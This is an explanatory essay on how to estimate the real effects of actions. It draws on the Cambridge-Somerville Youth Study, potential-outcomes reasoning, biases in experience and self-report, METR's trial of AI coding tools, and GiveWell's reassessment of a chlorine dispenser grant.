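# How to assess the real effects of an action

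## What the effect of an action is, and why it cannot be observed directly

The effect of an action is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the world in which the action was not taken never exists. Governments, charities and companies therefore estimate effects when they decide which programmes to keep, and much of medicine, economics and criminology consists of such estimates. Evaluators call this work impact evaluation, and statisticians call the underlying problem causal inference. Researchers developed the standard methods in fields with many patients, pupils or villages to compare. Funders of AI safety research face the same question with far less to compare, because the result they hope for is that a disaster does not happen.

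### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and Harvard professor, set up a study in working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, to test his belief that a steady adult friend from outside the family could keep a boy out of crime. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police put forward nearly 2,000 boys, some of whom their teachers called difficult and some average. Psychologists sorted 650 of them into 325 pairs, matched as closely as they could on age, family, health and temperament. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor and which got no special services (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*).

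The counselling ran from June 1939 to December 1945. A counsellor visited each boy about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. The counsellor helped him with reading and arithmetic, took him on trips, encouraged him to go to church and summer camp, and advised his parents. In 1942, petrol rationing and other wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs.

Researchers have gone back to the boys four times since. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) gives the results of the first two rounds. By 1948, 96 of the counselled boys and 92 of the others had appeared in court, counting all 325 original pairs. By 1956, among the 253 remaining pairs, 107 of the counselled men and 95 of the others had a conviction for a serious crime. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance, so neither round gave a clear sign that Cabot had been right or that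 he had done harm.

Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 round, began the third in 1975. She and her assistants traced the men through court, hospital and death records and sent questionnaires to most of those still alive. Her report, McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, became famous for the distance between the two kinds of evidence. Of the counselled men who replied, two-thirds said that the programme had helped them, in some cases by keeping them out of trouble. The comparison with the other group gave no support to that. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, collects the figures:

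| Measure, about 30 years after the programme | Counselled | Not counselled |
|---|---|---|
| Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Had received treatment for alcoholism (records) | 7% | 8% |
| Had received other treatment in a mental hospital | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Had two or more crimes on record, among men with any record | 78% | 67% |
| Had a white-collar or professional job (questionnaire) | 29% | 43% |

The 1978 results are more mixed than popular retellings such as Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, in which the counselled men come out worse on every measure. The groups were level on the crudest measures, and courts had convicted equal numbers of men from each. The differences appeared in finer measures, where the men Cabot's counsellors never visited did better. Among the men who had died, for instance, those who had been counselled died about six years younger on average. A second analysis,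 *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981), counted the men who had met with at least one of several misfortunes: conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. These made up 42 percent of the counselled men and 32 percent of the others.

The fourth round began in 2016, with Brandon Welsh as director, and its first results concern only deaths. By the end of 2017, 446 of the 506 men had died. In the 235 pairs where Welsh's team could trace both men, the risk of having died was 1.05 times as high for the counselled man, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11, which includes no difference. Welsh and colleagues conclude that the earlier harm to mortality did not persist into old age, but they cannot say why. This finding offers limited reassurance, because once nearly nine in ten men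 have died, comparing the number of deaths reveals little about any difference between the groups. On a more sensitive measure, the rate at which men died over the whole period, the estimate was 18 percent higher for the counselled men, with a range from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Those data are consistent with either no harm or moderate harm. None of the three rounds that looked at crime found the clear reduction Cabot had hoped for.

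### Output, outcome, counterfactual and effect

An *output* is what the actor directly produces. Cabot's programme produced visits, lessons and referrals. More than half of the boys had tutoring, by McCord's count, and over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention. An *outcome* is the state of the world that the actor wants to change, which for Cabot was mainly the boys' later conduct. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the action. The *effect*, or impact, is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual.

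A programme can deliver every output it promised, and good outcomes can follow, even if it had no effect. In 1956, 146 of the 253 counselled men had no conviction for a serious crime. Someone with only the programme's files could have claimed that it had saved 146 boys, but 158 men in the group that was not counselled had no such conviction either.

The counterfactual needs as careful a description as the action does, because an effect is always relative to some alternative. The statistician Paul Holland stresses this point in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which set out the version of the theory that most textbooks now follow. Cabot's staff withheld only their own services from the second group. Those boys still had school, church, relatives and whatever else Massachusetts offered in the 1940s, so the comparison measures what counselling added to all that. The same counselling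 might have had a different effect relative to another alternative, such as a monthly cheque to the family for what the counselling cost.

### Potential outcomes

The notation comes from the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, which Holland simplified. Each person *i* has two numbers. $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome if person *i* gets the treatment, and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome if the same person, over the same period, does not. The effect of the treatment on that person is

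$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Statisticians call a person's outcome with the treatment and their outcome without it potential outcomes. The person either gets the treatment or goes without, so only one of these outcomes ever occurs. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a nine-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course. A test at the end measures her score after the new course, but no test can measure the score she would have had after the old one. Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, treats this as a missing data problem in which at least half of the numbers needed to calculate the effect are always missing.

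Holland describes two ways around this problem. The first, which he calls scientific, relies on things staying the same. If a lamp was dark before somebody flicked the switch and lit just afterwards, almost everyone will accept that the switch lit it, because they assume that the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the lamp had been flickering all evening. The second, which he calls statistical, is to estimate the average effect in a population rather than the effect on an individual. This average effect is $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, where $E$ stands for the average. People who got the treatment supply information about the first term, and people who went without it supply information about the second. Both ways rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly. With the lamp, we have to assume that nothing else changed, and with the population, that the people who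 went without the treatment can stand in for those who got it.

That second assumption fails easily. Suppose four pupils can each choose whether to join a tutoring course. The table gives each pupil's potential exam scores with and without the course, although in practice no one could observe both.

| Pupil | Score without the course, Y(0) | Score with the course, Y(1) | True effect | Joined? | Score that anyone sees |
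|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 80 | 0 | yes | 80 |
| Omar | 70 | 70 | 0 | yes | 70 |
| Lena | 50 | 50 | 0 | no | 50 |
| Paul | 40 | 40 | 0 | no | 40 |

The course does nothing for anybody. Yet the two who joined average 75 and the two who stayed away average 45, and a brochure could truthfully report that participants score 30 points higher. The whole gap is a *selection effect*: a difference between groups that comes from who entered them and owes nothing to the action. With *J* for those who joined and *N* for those who did not, the gap that anyone can see splits into two parts:

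$$E[Y(1)|J] - E[Y(0)|N] = \big(E[Y(1)|J] - E[Y(0)|J]\big) + \big(E[Y(0)|J] - E[Y(0)|N]\big)$$

The first bracket on the right is the effect on those who joined, here 75 − 75 = 0. The second is the selection effect, here 75 − 45 = 30. Both brackets contain $E[Y(0)|J]$, the average score the joiners would have had without the course, which cannot be observed. Adding more pupils of the same sort would make the observed difference of 30 more precise, but it would be just as misleading about the effect of the course.

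Selection can also hide a benefit. Suppose the course adds 10 points for everyone, but only the two weak pupils join. Lena and Paul score 60 and 50, while Ruth and Omar still score 80 and 70. The course appears to lower its participants' scores by 20 points, because a selection effect of −30 outweighs the true effect of +10.

Cabot used the coin to prevent this, because a boy's promise could not affect the toss. But selection bias returned when the staff reduced the study during the war. Gottfredson reports that they dropped about 60 counselled boys who seemed to have few needs, together with their partners. They chose the counselled boys because they were doing well, but dropped the partners regardless of how they were doing, which biased the comparison against the programme. The remaining groups differed only slightly on the traits the psychologists had used for matching, but on 19 of 20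 traits the difference favoured the boys without counsellors. This may account for some of the harm in McCord's figures.

The leading explanation of the harm has a similar weakness. Late in her career, McCord and two colleagues compared counselled boys who had been to summer camp more than once with their matched partners, and found bad outcomes more common among the campers by about ten to one. They suspected that boys at camp, with few adults around, had rewarded one another's boasts of misbehaviour. But counsellors chose who went to camp, and may have chosen boys who were already heading for trouble. McCord also found that the harm was greater where the counselling was longer and more frequent (Zane, 2016), but this may have the same cause, since counsellors had reason to spend more time on the boys who worried them most.

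Even a clean comparison gives only an average. An average effect of zero can mean that the programme did nothing to anyone, or that it helped some boys and hurt others. Helen Witmer, who evaluated the programme in the 1940s, leaned toward the second view. The boys she thought had gained already had other support, and many of the most troubled seemed to come out worse. McCord looked for a difference between boys with good and bad early prospects and found none. A man who told her that his counsellor had kept him out of prison may have been right about himself, and a comparison of group averages cannot prove him wrong.

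### Three questions that need separate answers

Assessing an action involves three separate questions: whether the outcome changed, whether the action caused the change, and whether the change was worth what was given up for it. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Measuring an outcome at two dates shows whether it changed, but not whether the action changed it. If boys who stole at twelve had stopped by twenty, a counsellor could see the change himself. To know whether the counselling caused it, he would also need to know the counterfactual, which is how many of the boys would have stopped anyway. He cannot learn this by measuring only the counselled boys, however carefully he does it.

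We can judge whether an action was worth its cost only after estimating its effect. The Cambridge-Somerville study started with $500,000 in 1935 dollars, roughly $1,500 for each of the 325 boys who were to have a counsellor, and no one has been able to detect any reduction in crime from it. But an action usually has several effects, and some may be good and others bad. In the early 1980s, Gottfredson ran an experiment in schools in Charleston, South Carolina, which gave pupils at risk of failing extra teaching and counselling. Of those in the final year, 76 percent graduated, compared with 42 percent of those who had no such help, but the helped pupils also reported more involvement with drugs. We can estimate both effects statistically, but that doesn't settle whether the higher graduation rate outweighs the greater involvement with drugs. Similarly, whether the fond memories that Cabot's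 men had of their counsellors count as a benefit depends on whether a funder values companionship for its own sake or cares only about crime.

No effort can supply the missing counterfactual, and there are other obstacles too. Effects take time to appear. This study found no difference after three years or after eleven, harm after thirty, and no clear difference in deaths after seventy-two. Effects also have several causes. The counselled boys got visits, lessons and sometimes a camp, and then lived through a world war, so even a sound comparison shows only what the services did together. Actions also affect people they were not aimed at, which is why Welsh and colleagues now want to know how the men's children fared as well. Finally, people who carry out an action want it to have succeeded. Gregory Boyle, a priest who founded a large programme for former gang members in Los Angeles, told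 Freakonomics Radio that the former gang members would not come if it did not work. The first evaluators of Cabot's programme found no effect, but thought it likely that the benefits would show once the boys matured. In *Cures that harm*, McCord (2003) complained of biased investigation and a general reluctance to see that good intentions can do damage. She herself had expected her follow-up to show a benefit, and when the computer gave the opposite result, she suspected a mistake and redid the whole analysis.

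## Why experience and self-report mislead

People who run or go through a programme know it far more closely than any evaluator does. Many of the counselled men praised Cabot's programme, but the comparison between his two groups did not support their praise. Still, experience teaches people a great deal, and psychologists have identified some of the conditions under which it does.

### When experience teaches

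The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew the main distinction, between kind and wicked learning environments, in 2001. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, illustrate it by retelling a story about a physician in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century. He was famous for recognising typhoid before other doctors could. He felt each patient's tongue for signs of the disease before announcing his forecast. His forecasts always came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

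Hogarth called a learning environment *wicked* when feedback is missing, poor or misleading, and *kind* when feedback is accurate, plentiful and connects each outcome to the judgement it bears on. The 2015 paper defines the terms more exactly by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases to which they later apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a test that has picked good staff for years can mislead a personnel manager who doesn't notice that the local university has lowered its admission standards. More experience reduces random error, but it may not reduce a systematic mismatch.

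Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under severe time pressure. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain.

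Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough for some signs to dependably predict what follows, and when the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine meet these conditions, while picking stocks and forecasting politics years ahead do not. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because it depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak information can be very consistent.

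A professional can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They give the example of psychotherapists, who get ample feedback on their short-term judgements but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term failures. Cabot's counsellors were in much the same position, since they could see at once whether a boy had enjoyed a trip but had to wait years to learn whether he would go to prison.

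Judging an action's effect is even harder than predicting an outcome. A nurse who suspects an infection can soon check her guess against a blood test, but no such test can tell a counsellor whether he kept a boy out of court. So people can become good at predicting outcomes and remain bad at estimating effects. An experiment with computer programmers measured both abilities in the same people.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

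In 2025 METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who worked on large, mature open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

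Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The researchers randomised 25 early tasks differently, and found that leaving them out made little difference. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. Developers recorded their screens, sent the finished work for the project's usual review, and reported how many minutes they spent.

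The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The measure of the effect was

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time without AI}]} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
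| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95 percent confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers were slower with AI, but after finishing they still believed they had been faster. Tasks took 34 percent longer with AI on raw average. However, the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for that reduced the slowdown to 19 percent.

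The developers did have a good sense of which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Kahneman and Klein would lead one to expect this, since a programmer finds out within hours how long a job took. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so practice had not shown them how AI changed the time a task took.

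Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left AI less to add. On 74 tasks with usable screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and were idle a little more. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken easier work for quicker work, although the trial cannot establish that.

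The slowdown itself calls for caution because the interval nearly reaches zero, the sample was 16 people, and they worked in conditions that suited AI badly. Becker and colleagues say that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also describes the tools of early 2025, and METR's follow-up experiment, which ran into selection effects, has not settled how much has changed since. The evidence for a gap between belief and measurement is stronger. METR considered making the gap its headline finding because the whole interval lies far from what developers believed and because the gap seemed more likely to hold elsewhere.

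### What a survey can add

METR then ran its own survey, published in May 2026. Between February and April, it asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how AI tools affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked how much more *value* people produced, since a chart that takes an hour with AI instead of a day may hardly matter to the project. The medians for value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

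One of the value questions asked directly for a counterfactual, the number of months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. There are reasons to doubt the answers. They differed noticeably from the answers to another question, which METR had designed to produce equivalent answers. Seven people also claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

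METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that their estimates were more accurate because they knew about the trial, but they may have overcorrected, or they may do a different kind of work. Enthusiasts may also be overrepresented, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

METR still sees some use in surveys, which are cheap, cover many kinds of work, and are easy for AI companies to run on their own staff. They can also cover questions that are hard to study by experiment, such as which uses of AI people find most helpful. But METR warns that the answers may not match reality, and that even consistent answers don't show that they do. It recommends defining the quantity being measured more carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may have better grounds for a comparison. The survey is good evidence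 that technical workers believe they gain more from AI than they did a year earlier. Their output may really have doubled, and METR calls averages of that size "not implausible", but the survey cannot confirm it.

People also see only their own part of the work. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records on 22,000 developers that the company Faros AI had gathered by May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code grew several times faster, as did bugs and incidents. Developers were not randomly assigned AI tools, so AI may not account for all of this growth. Still, a developer asked about her own speed would have no reason to mention the extra time a colleague spent reviewing code.

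### Regression to the mean

Honest and careful observers can record everything correctly and still misjudge an action's effect, because of which cases they see and when. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to pupils who scored 20 points below average on a test, and then tests them again. A score depends partly on lasting ability and partly on luck, such as how the pupil slept and which questions came up. The low scorers had, on average, worse luck than usual on the first test and are unlikely to have it again, so their average score would probably rise even without the lessons.

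If both tests have the same average $\mu$ and the same spread, and the scores have a correlation of $r$, then the expected second score of a pupil who first scored $Y_1$ is

$$E[Y_2 \mid Y_1] = \mu + r(Y_1 - \mu)$$

If pupils' scores on two tests have a straight-line relationship and a correlation of 0.5, pupils who were 20 points below average on the first test will be, on average, 10 points below it on the second. They will have improved by 10 points even if the lessons did nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It also means that pupils who were 20 points above average will lose 10 points on average. A teacher who scolded the worst pupils and praised the best could mistakenly conclude that scolding works and praise does harm.

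This false improvement is smaller when the correlation is higher. At 0.9, the weak pupils would gain only 2 points without help. Choosing pupils by their average on two earlier tests also reduces the problem. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, pupils whose average is 20 points below the mean will gain about 7 points rather than 10. Comparing them with equally weak pupils who get no lessons is better protection, because both groups will regress by the same amount.

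People do not intuitively expect extreme results to be followed by more average ones. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people choose one as exceptional as her early reading. But early reading predicts later grades only weakly, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's. Someone who expects a high score to repeat will probably expect a low one to repeat too, and will credit any lessons taken in between when it does not. This mistake is easy to make when judging many helping programmes, because people tend to seek help when their problems are at their worst.

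### Selective feedback

An employer sees how the people she hired turn out, but never how the people she rejected would have done. Suppose 100 people apply, she hires the 20 who interview best, and 16 of them do well. She can't tell from this whether her interviews work, though she may think they do. If 64 of the 80 people she rejected would also have done well, the success rate would have been 80 percent in both groups, and her interviews did no better than choosing at random. If only 8 of the 80 would have done well, the interviews were excellent. Her records would look the same in both cases, even after another ten years of hiring in the same way.

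What happens after the choice can further distort the evidence about whether it was a good one. Hogarth and colleagues point out that new staff may get excellent mentors, whose help makes the selection test look better than it is. The typhoid doctor is an extreme case, since his examination caused the typhoid that he took as proof he was right.

Failures can also disappear from the record later. Investment companies close funds that perform badly, so the average past return of the funds still open overstates what an investor would have earned. A grant-maker who follows only the projects she funded has the same problem as the employer, and so does a training programme that relies on alumni surveys. The employer could test her interviews by hiring some people who did badly in them, but she would have to be prepared for several to fail.

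### The hot stove effect

People also control how much they learn about an option by choosing whether to try it again. If a charity's first two attempts at a new kind of project go badly, it may give up on the idea and never find out whether those attempts were just unlucky. Had they been lucky, the charity would have continued, and later results would have corrected its optimism. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The paper shows that the effect biases choices against risky and new options in particular.

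Giving up entirely is not necessary for the bias to arise. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, works through a case in which the learner only tries a disappointing option less often. The option's true average payoff is zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive, or once more if it was negative. Later tries average zero, so the final impression depends on how far they dilute the start:

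| Average of the first two tries | Further tries | Expected average of all tries |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 2 ÷ 12 = +0.17 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 ÷ 3 = −0.67 |

Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad one affects the learner's final impression much more. If an option is worth zero and its payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of learners' final averages is −0.14, and about 59 percent of learners finish with a negative impression. With a standard deviation of 5, the average error is five times as large, which helps explain why learners undervalue risky options most.

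The learner in this example makes no careless mistake, since he takes a plain average of everything he saw. Denrell also considers learners who follow Bayes' rule, which allows for how little evidence they have. Their beliefs are right on average across all learners, but under similar assumptions most of them still end up too pessimistic. Denrell reports that laboratory experiments support the effect in individuals. A study of company executives also found signs of it in the risks they took.

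Organisations can guard against abandoning good ideas too early by giving new ideas a fixed number of trials before judging them. Denrell and March warn that any such protection will also keep people with bad options for longer. A funder has to decide which mistake would do more harm, and the answer will differ between a cheap pilot and a treatment that may be hurting people.

### What practitioners know

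Practitioners often reply that they know things no measurement picks up, and sometimes they are right. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified the signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a course for new staff.

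An evaluator who ignored these nurses because they could not explain their judgements would have lost valuable information. But the nurses had seen many sick babies, and they soon learned from the tests whether they had been right. Experienced judgement is less reliable where signs are weak and feedback is poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the difficulty of the tasks than to any stupidity in the professionals, since people usually find clear signs when they exist.

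Practitioners may also notice a real effect that an evaluator failed to measure. METR's trial measured time. If AI made the developers' work less tiring, as some of them said, that was a benefit to them even though they took 19 percent longer. Their estimate of speed was wrong, but their remarks about effort could still have helped METR decide what else to measure.

Self-reports are most useful when they are about things the person could observe. A participant can say whether the counsellor came, what they did together, and whether the visits were a burden. A developer can say that the AI kept missing something everyone on the project knows, which is a clue to why it failed. Reports made soon after the event are more reliable than memories, and a forecast written down in advance is better still, because someone can later check it. Observation isn't enough to answer "How much did this help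 you?", because the person has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the help, which they never experienced.

METR's trial relied on self-report even for its main result, since the developers reported how long each task took. They could have skewed those times, but people who believed that AI saved time would more likely have skewed them in its favour, and other measures of time gave similar results. Becker and colleagues used the reported times to calculate AI's effect themselves, by comparing tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid its use.

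## Writing down the expected chain of effects and checking each step

The programmers in METR's trial wrote down how long they expected each task to take before they started it, so METR could later show how far they had misjudged AI's effect. Most organisations don't record their predictions. If a charity hopes to halve illness in a district but cuts it by only a tenth, it can still call that a success, and its staff may sincerely remember having hoped for about that much.

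A written plan makes this harder. It is usually a *theory of change*, which sets out the steps by which someone expects an action to change an outcome. Cabot's would have had three steps: a counsellor befriends a boy, the boy comes to share the counsellor's standards, and the boy stays out of court. Cabot's staff could count the visits, but these were part of only the first step.

### How to write the plan

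It helps to work backwards from the outcome, numbering each step, until the chain reaches something the organisation does itself. Each step should be a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "On an unannounced visit, half the households that use this well will have chlorine in their drinking water", rather than "We will raise awareness of safe water", which can hardly fail. At least one step should state the counterfactual, such as what people would have drunk without the programme.

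Next, each step needs a forecast and a range, because errors at different steps multiply. Suppose a charity plans to install 100 chlorine dispensers, expects 200 people to draw water beside each one, and expects half of those people to add chlorine. It would reach 100 × 200 × 0.5 = 10,000 people. If each of the three numbers turns out 20 percent lower, it will reach only 5,120. For a step that either happens or doesn't, such as a government granting permission, the forecast is a probability. If a chain has four such steps, and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all four happen is 41 percent.

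The planners should then write down who will measure each step, with what instrument, on which people and by what date, and which result would count as failure. A threshold is most useful when it is tied to a decision, such as the charity installing no more dispensers if fewer than 35 percent of households use them. The planners should date the document and give a copy to someone else before they act. If they later change their forecast, they should add the new one under its own date and leave the old one in place.

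### A grant for chlorine dispensers

GiveWell, an American non-profit that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, does much of this and publishes the results. In January 2022 it recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million for Dispensers for Safe Water, which the charity Evidence Action runs in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. A dispenser is a tank of liquid chlorine beside a shared well or spring. People turn a valve to put a dose in a jerrycan, then fill the can with water. The chlorine kills germs that cause diarrhoea. Volunteers called promoters look after the dispensers and encourage their neighbours to use them.

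GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, published later in 2022, set out the reasons for the grant, the data that Evidence Action would collect, and some forecasts. GiveWell estimated that the programme would do six to seven times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, giving cash to poor households. In September 2025 it published a *lookback*, which compares what a grant achieved with what the funder had predicted. The table divides the reasoning for the grant into five steps, and its last column gives what the lookback reported about each.

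| Step | Expected in 2022 | Reported in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Action installs and maintains dispensers | About 51,000 in operation | About 53,000 at the end of 2023 |
| People draw water beside them | 261 people per dispenser in new parts of Uganda, 181 in new parts of Malawi | 269 and 187 in early data from Evidence Action |
| They add chlorine | 55% of households | 56% in Evidence Action's data, which GiveWell by then doubted |
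| Fewer young children die | Inferred from earlier randomised trials | Not tested by this grant |
| Other funders would not have paid | 10% to 20% chance that they would have | Not investigated in depth |

The programme did very well on the first step. Evidence Action had promised about 12,000 new dispensers in each of Uganda and Malawi and installed slightly more, despite an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and a cyclone in Malawi. It spent 8 percent less than planned in the first two years.

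GiveWell had also made 13 forecasts, each with a confidence level and a date. Its average confidence was 65 percent, so if it was well calibrated, it should have been right about eight or nine times. It was right seven times, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance. Most of its mistakes came from expecting the programme to expand faster than it did.

Two of the forecasts show why wording and dates matter. GiveWell gave a 70 percent chance that use of chlorine in the new areas would be "within 10%" of use in the older ones. Evidence Action reported 51 percent in the new parts of Malawi, against 60 percent before. GiveWell counted the forecast as correct, which it is only if "within 10%" meant percentage points, because the new figure is 9 points lower but 15 percent lower in relative terms. The other forecast was that in April 2023 the programme would still look at least six to eight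 times as good as cash. GiveWell didn't update its calculation in time, and the page about the grant lists the forecast as impossible to resolve. The lookback moved the date to October 2024 and scored the forecast as wrong.

None of the 13 forecasts covered whether Evidence Action's chlorine measurements were accurate, which was a bigger gap. GiveWell used those same measurements to score its forecast about chlorine use, so the forecast could be scored as correct even if far fewer people were using the dispensers than predicted.

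### What outside surveys found

The first warning came from a study in western Kenya of how water treatment affects child deaths, which GiveWell was helping to pay for. Some of the villages in the study also had dispensers. In March 2024 the researchers and Evidence Action shared a comparison of their data from 2019 to 2021. In the villages that both had covered, the study's estimate of how many people drank chlorinated water was only a third of Evidence Action's. The comparison was rough because the two groups had used different methods and visited at different times, partly during the pandemic.

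In response to the warning, Evidence Action arranged two surveys in the same 69 Kenyan villages at the same time in late 2024. Its own staff repeated their routine monitoring while outside surveyors tried to reach every household. From the results, Evidence Action estimated that 566,000 people in Kenya were using dispensers, about 40 percent fewer than the 898,000 it had believed.

GiveWell's lookback of September 2025 relied on this survey. It lowered the estimated number of users in Kenya by 40 percent. It had no direct evidence from Uganda or Malawi, so it guessed a reduction of 25 percent there, which it called very provisional. On those assumptions, the grant was about five times as cost-effective as cash transfers and had averted about 1,900 deaths in 2022 and 2023, rather than 2,300. Later surveys have superseded the guess, so the cost-effectiveness estimate and the estimate of 1,900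 deaths are no longer current.

GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action* (2025) describes the plan for those surveys. GiveWell paid the two research organisations in the title about $926,000. They planned to visit about 5,100 households in 160 villages in Uganda and Malawi, including some villages with another kind of chlorination device. One set of visits would start from a full list of households in each village. In the same villages, surveyors independent of Evidence Action would repeat its routine method. If they got accurate results, the fault would lie in how Evidence Action's staff had carried out the method.

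The error was much larger than in Kenya. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that about 70 percent fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than Evidence Action's monitoring had indicated. In a GiveWell podcast recorded in February 2026, Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's work on water, put the total for the two countries at fewer than 2 million people instead of 5 million.

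It is less clear why so few people used the dispensers. About 30 percent of the dispensers the researchers sampled were empty, but some families chlorinated their water even when the dispenser was empty, and others left a full one unused. Evidence Action suspects the main difficulty was getting people to keep up the habit, and is still investigating how much operational failures contributed.

GiveWell then declined to renew the grant in Uganda and Malawi, because it estimated that renewal would do only twice as much good as giving people cash, and it required eight times as much. Evidence Action applied its own limit of $690 for each year of life saved from death or illness. The programme cost $1,061 per year saved in Malawi, so Evidence Action is leaving the country over 24 months. In Uganda, it is keeping a little over half of its dispensers, in areas where the cost was $618. Both organisations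 think the programme still helps people, but that the money can do more good elsewhere.

The page about the 2022 grant still has the older numbers. In December 2025, GiveWell added a note there that repeats the estimate of five times cash and mentions the independent surveys without giving their results, although Evidence Action was using the survey data in its own calculations by November. The later figure of two times cash is for a possible renewal, not the original grant, so it doesn't directly replace the earlier estimate.

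### How small errors tripled the estimate

Evidence Action had a sensible monitoring procedure on paper. About once a quarter, its monitoring staff visited randomly chosen water points unannounced. The promoter helped them list the households that used the water point. The surveyor picked four at random, asked each for some stored drinking water, and tested it for chlorine. GiveWell had reviewed the procedure before making the grant, and Evidence Action had adopted its suggestions.

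The first problem was that surveyors may not have visited the households they had drawn. They made the selection on paper, so nobody could check afterwards. Surveyors had daily quotas, and if a family was out it was easy to try next door. They may also have favoured the most enthusiastic or nearest households. Crossett cannot prove this, but in Evidence Action's monitoring 66 percent of households said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30 percent in the independent survey.

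The second problem was the chlorine test. The surveyor adds a chemical that turns chlorinated water pink and matches the shade by eye against a colour wheel. The result can change with the light or the background, and Crossett found in India that even the reflection of her red shirt made it harder to read. In the independent survey, about 40 percent of positive readings were at the faintest shade on the wheel. When Evidence Action began requiring a photograph of every test, the share of households recorded as having chlorine fell by 20 percentage points.

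The surveyors were also Evidence Action's own staff and worked alongside the people running the programme. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says there was no fraud. But a surveyor who hopes the programme is working is likely to record chlorine if the water might be very slightly pink. Evidence Action's supervisors telephoned 5 to 10 percent of the households, and its analysts looked at locations and times. Those checks could catch a surveyor who had invented a visit, but not one who had visited the wrong house or misread the colour.

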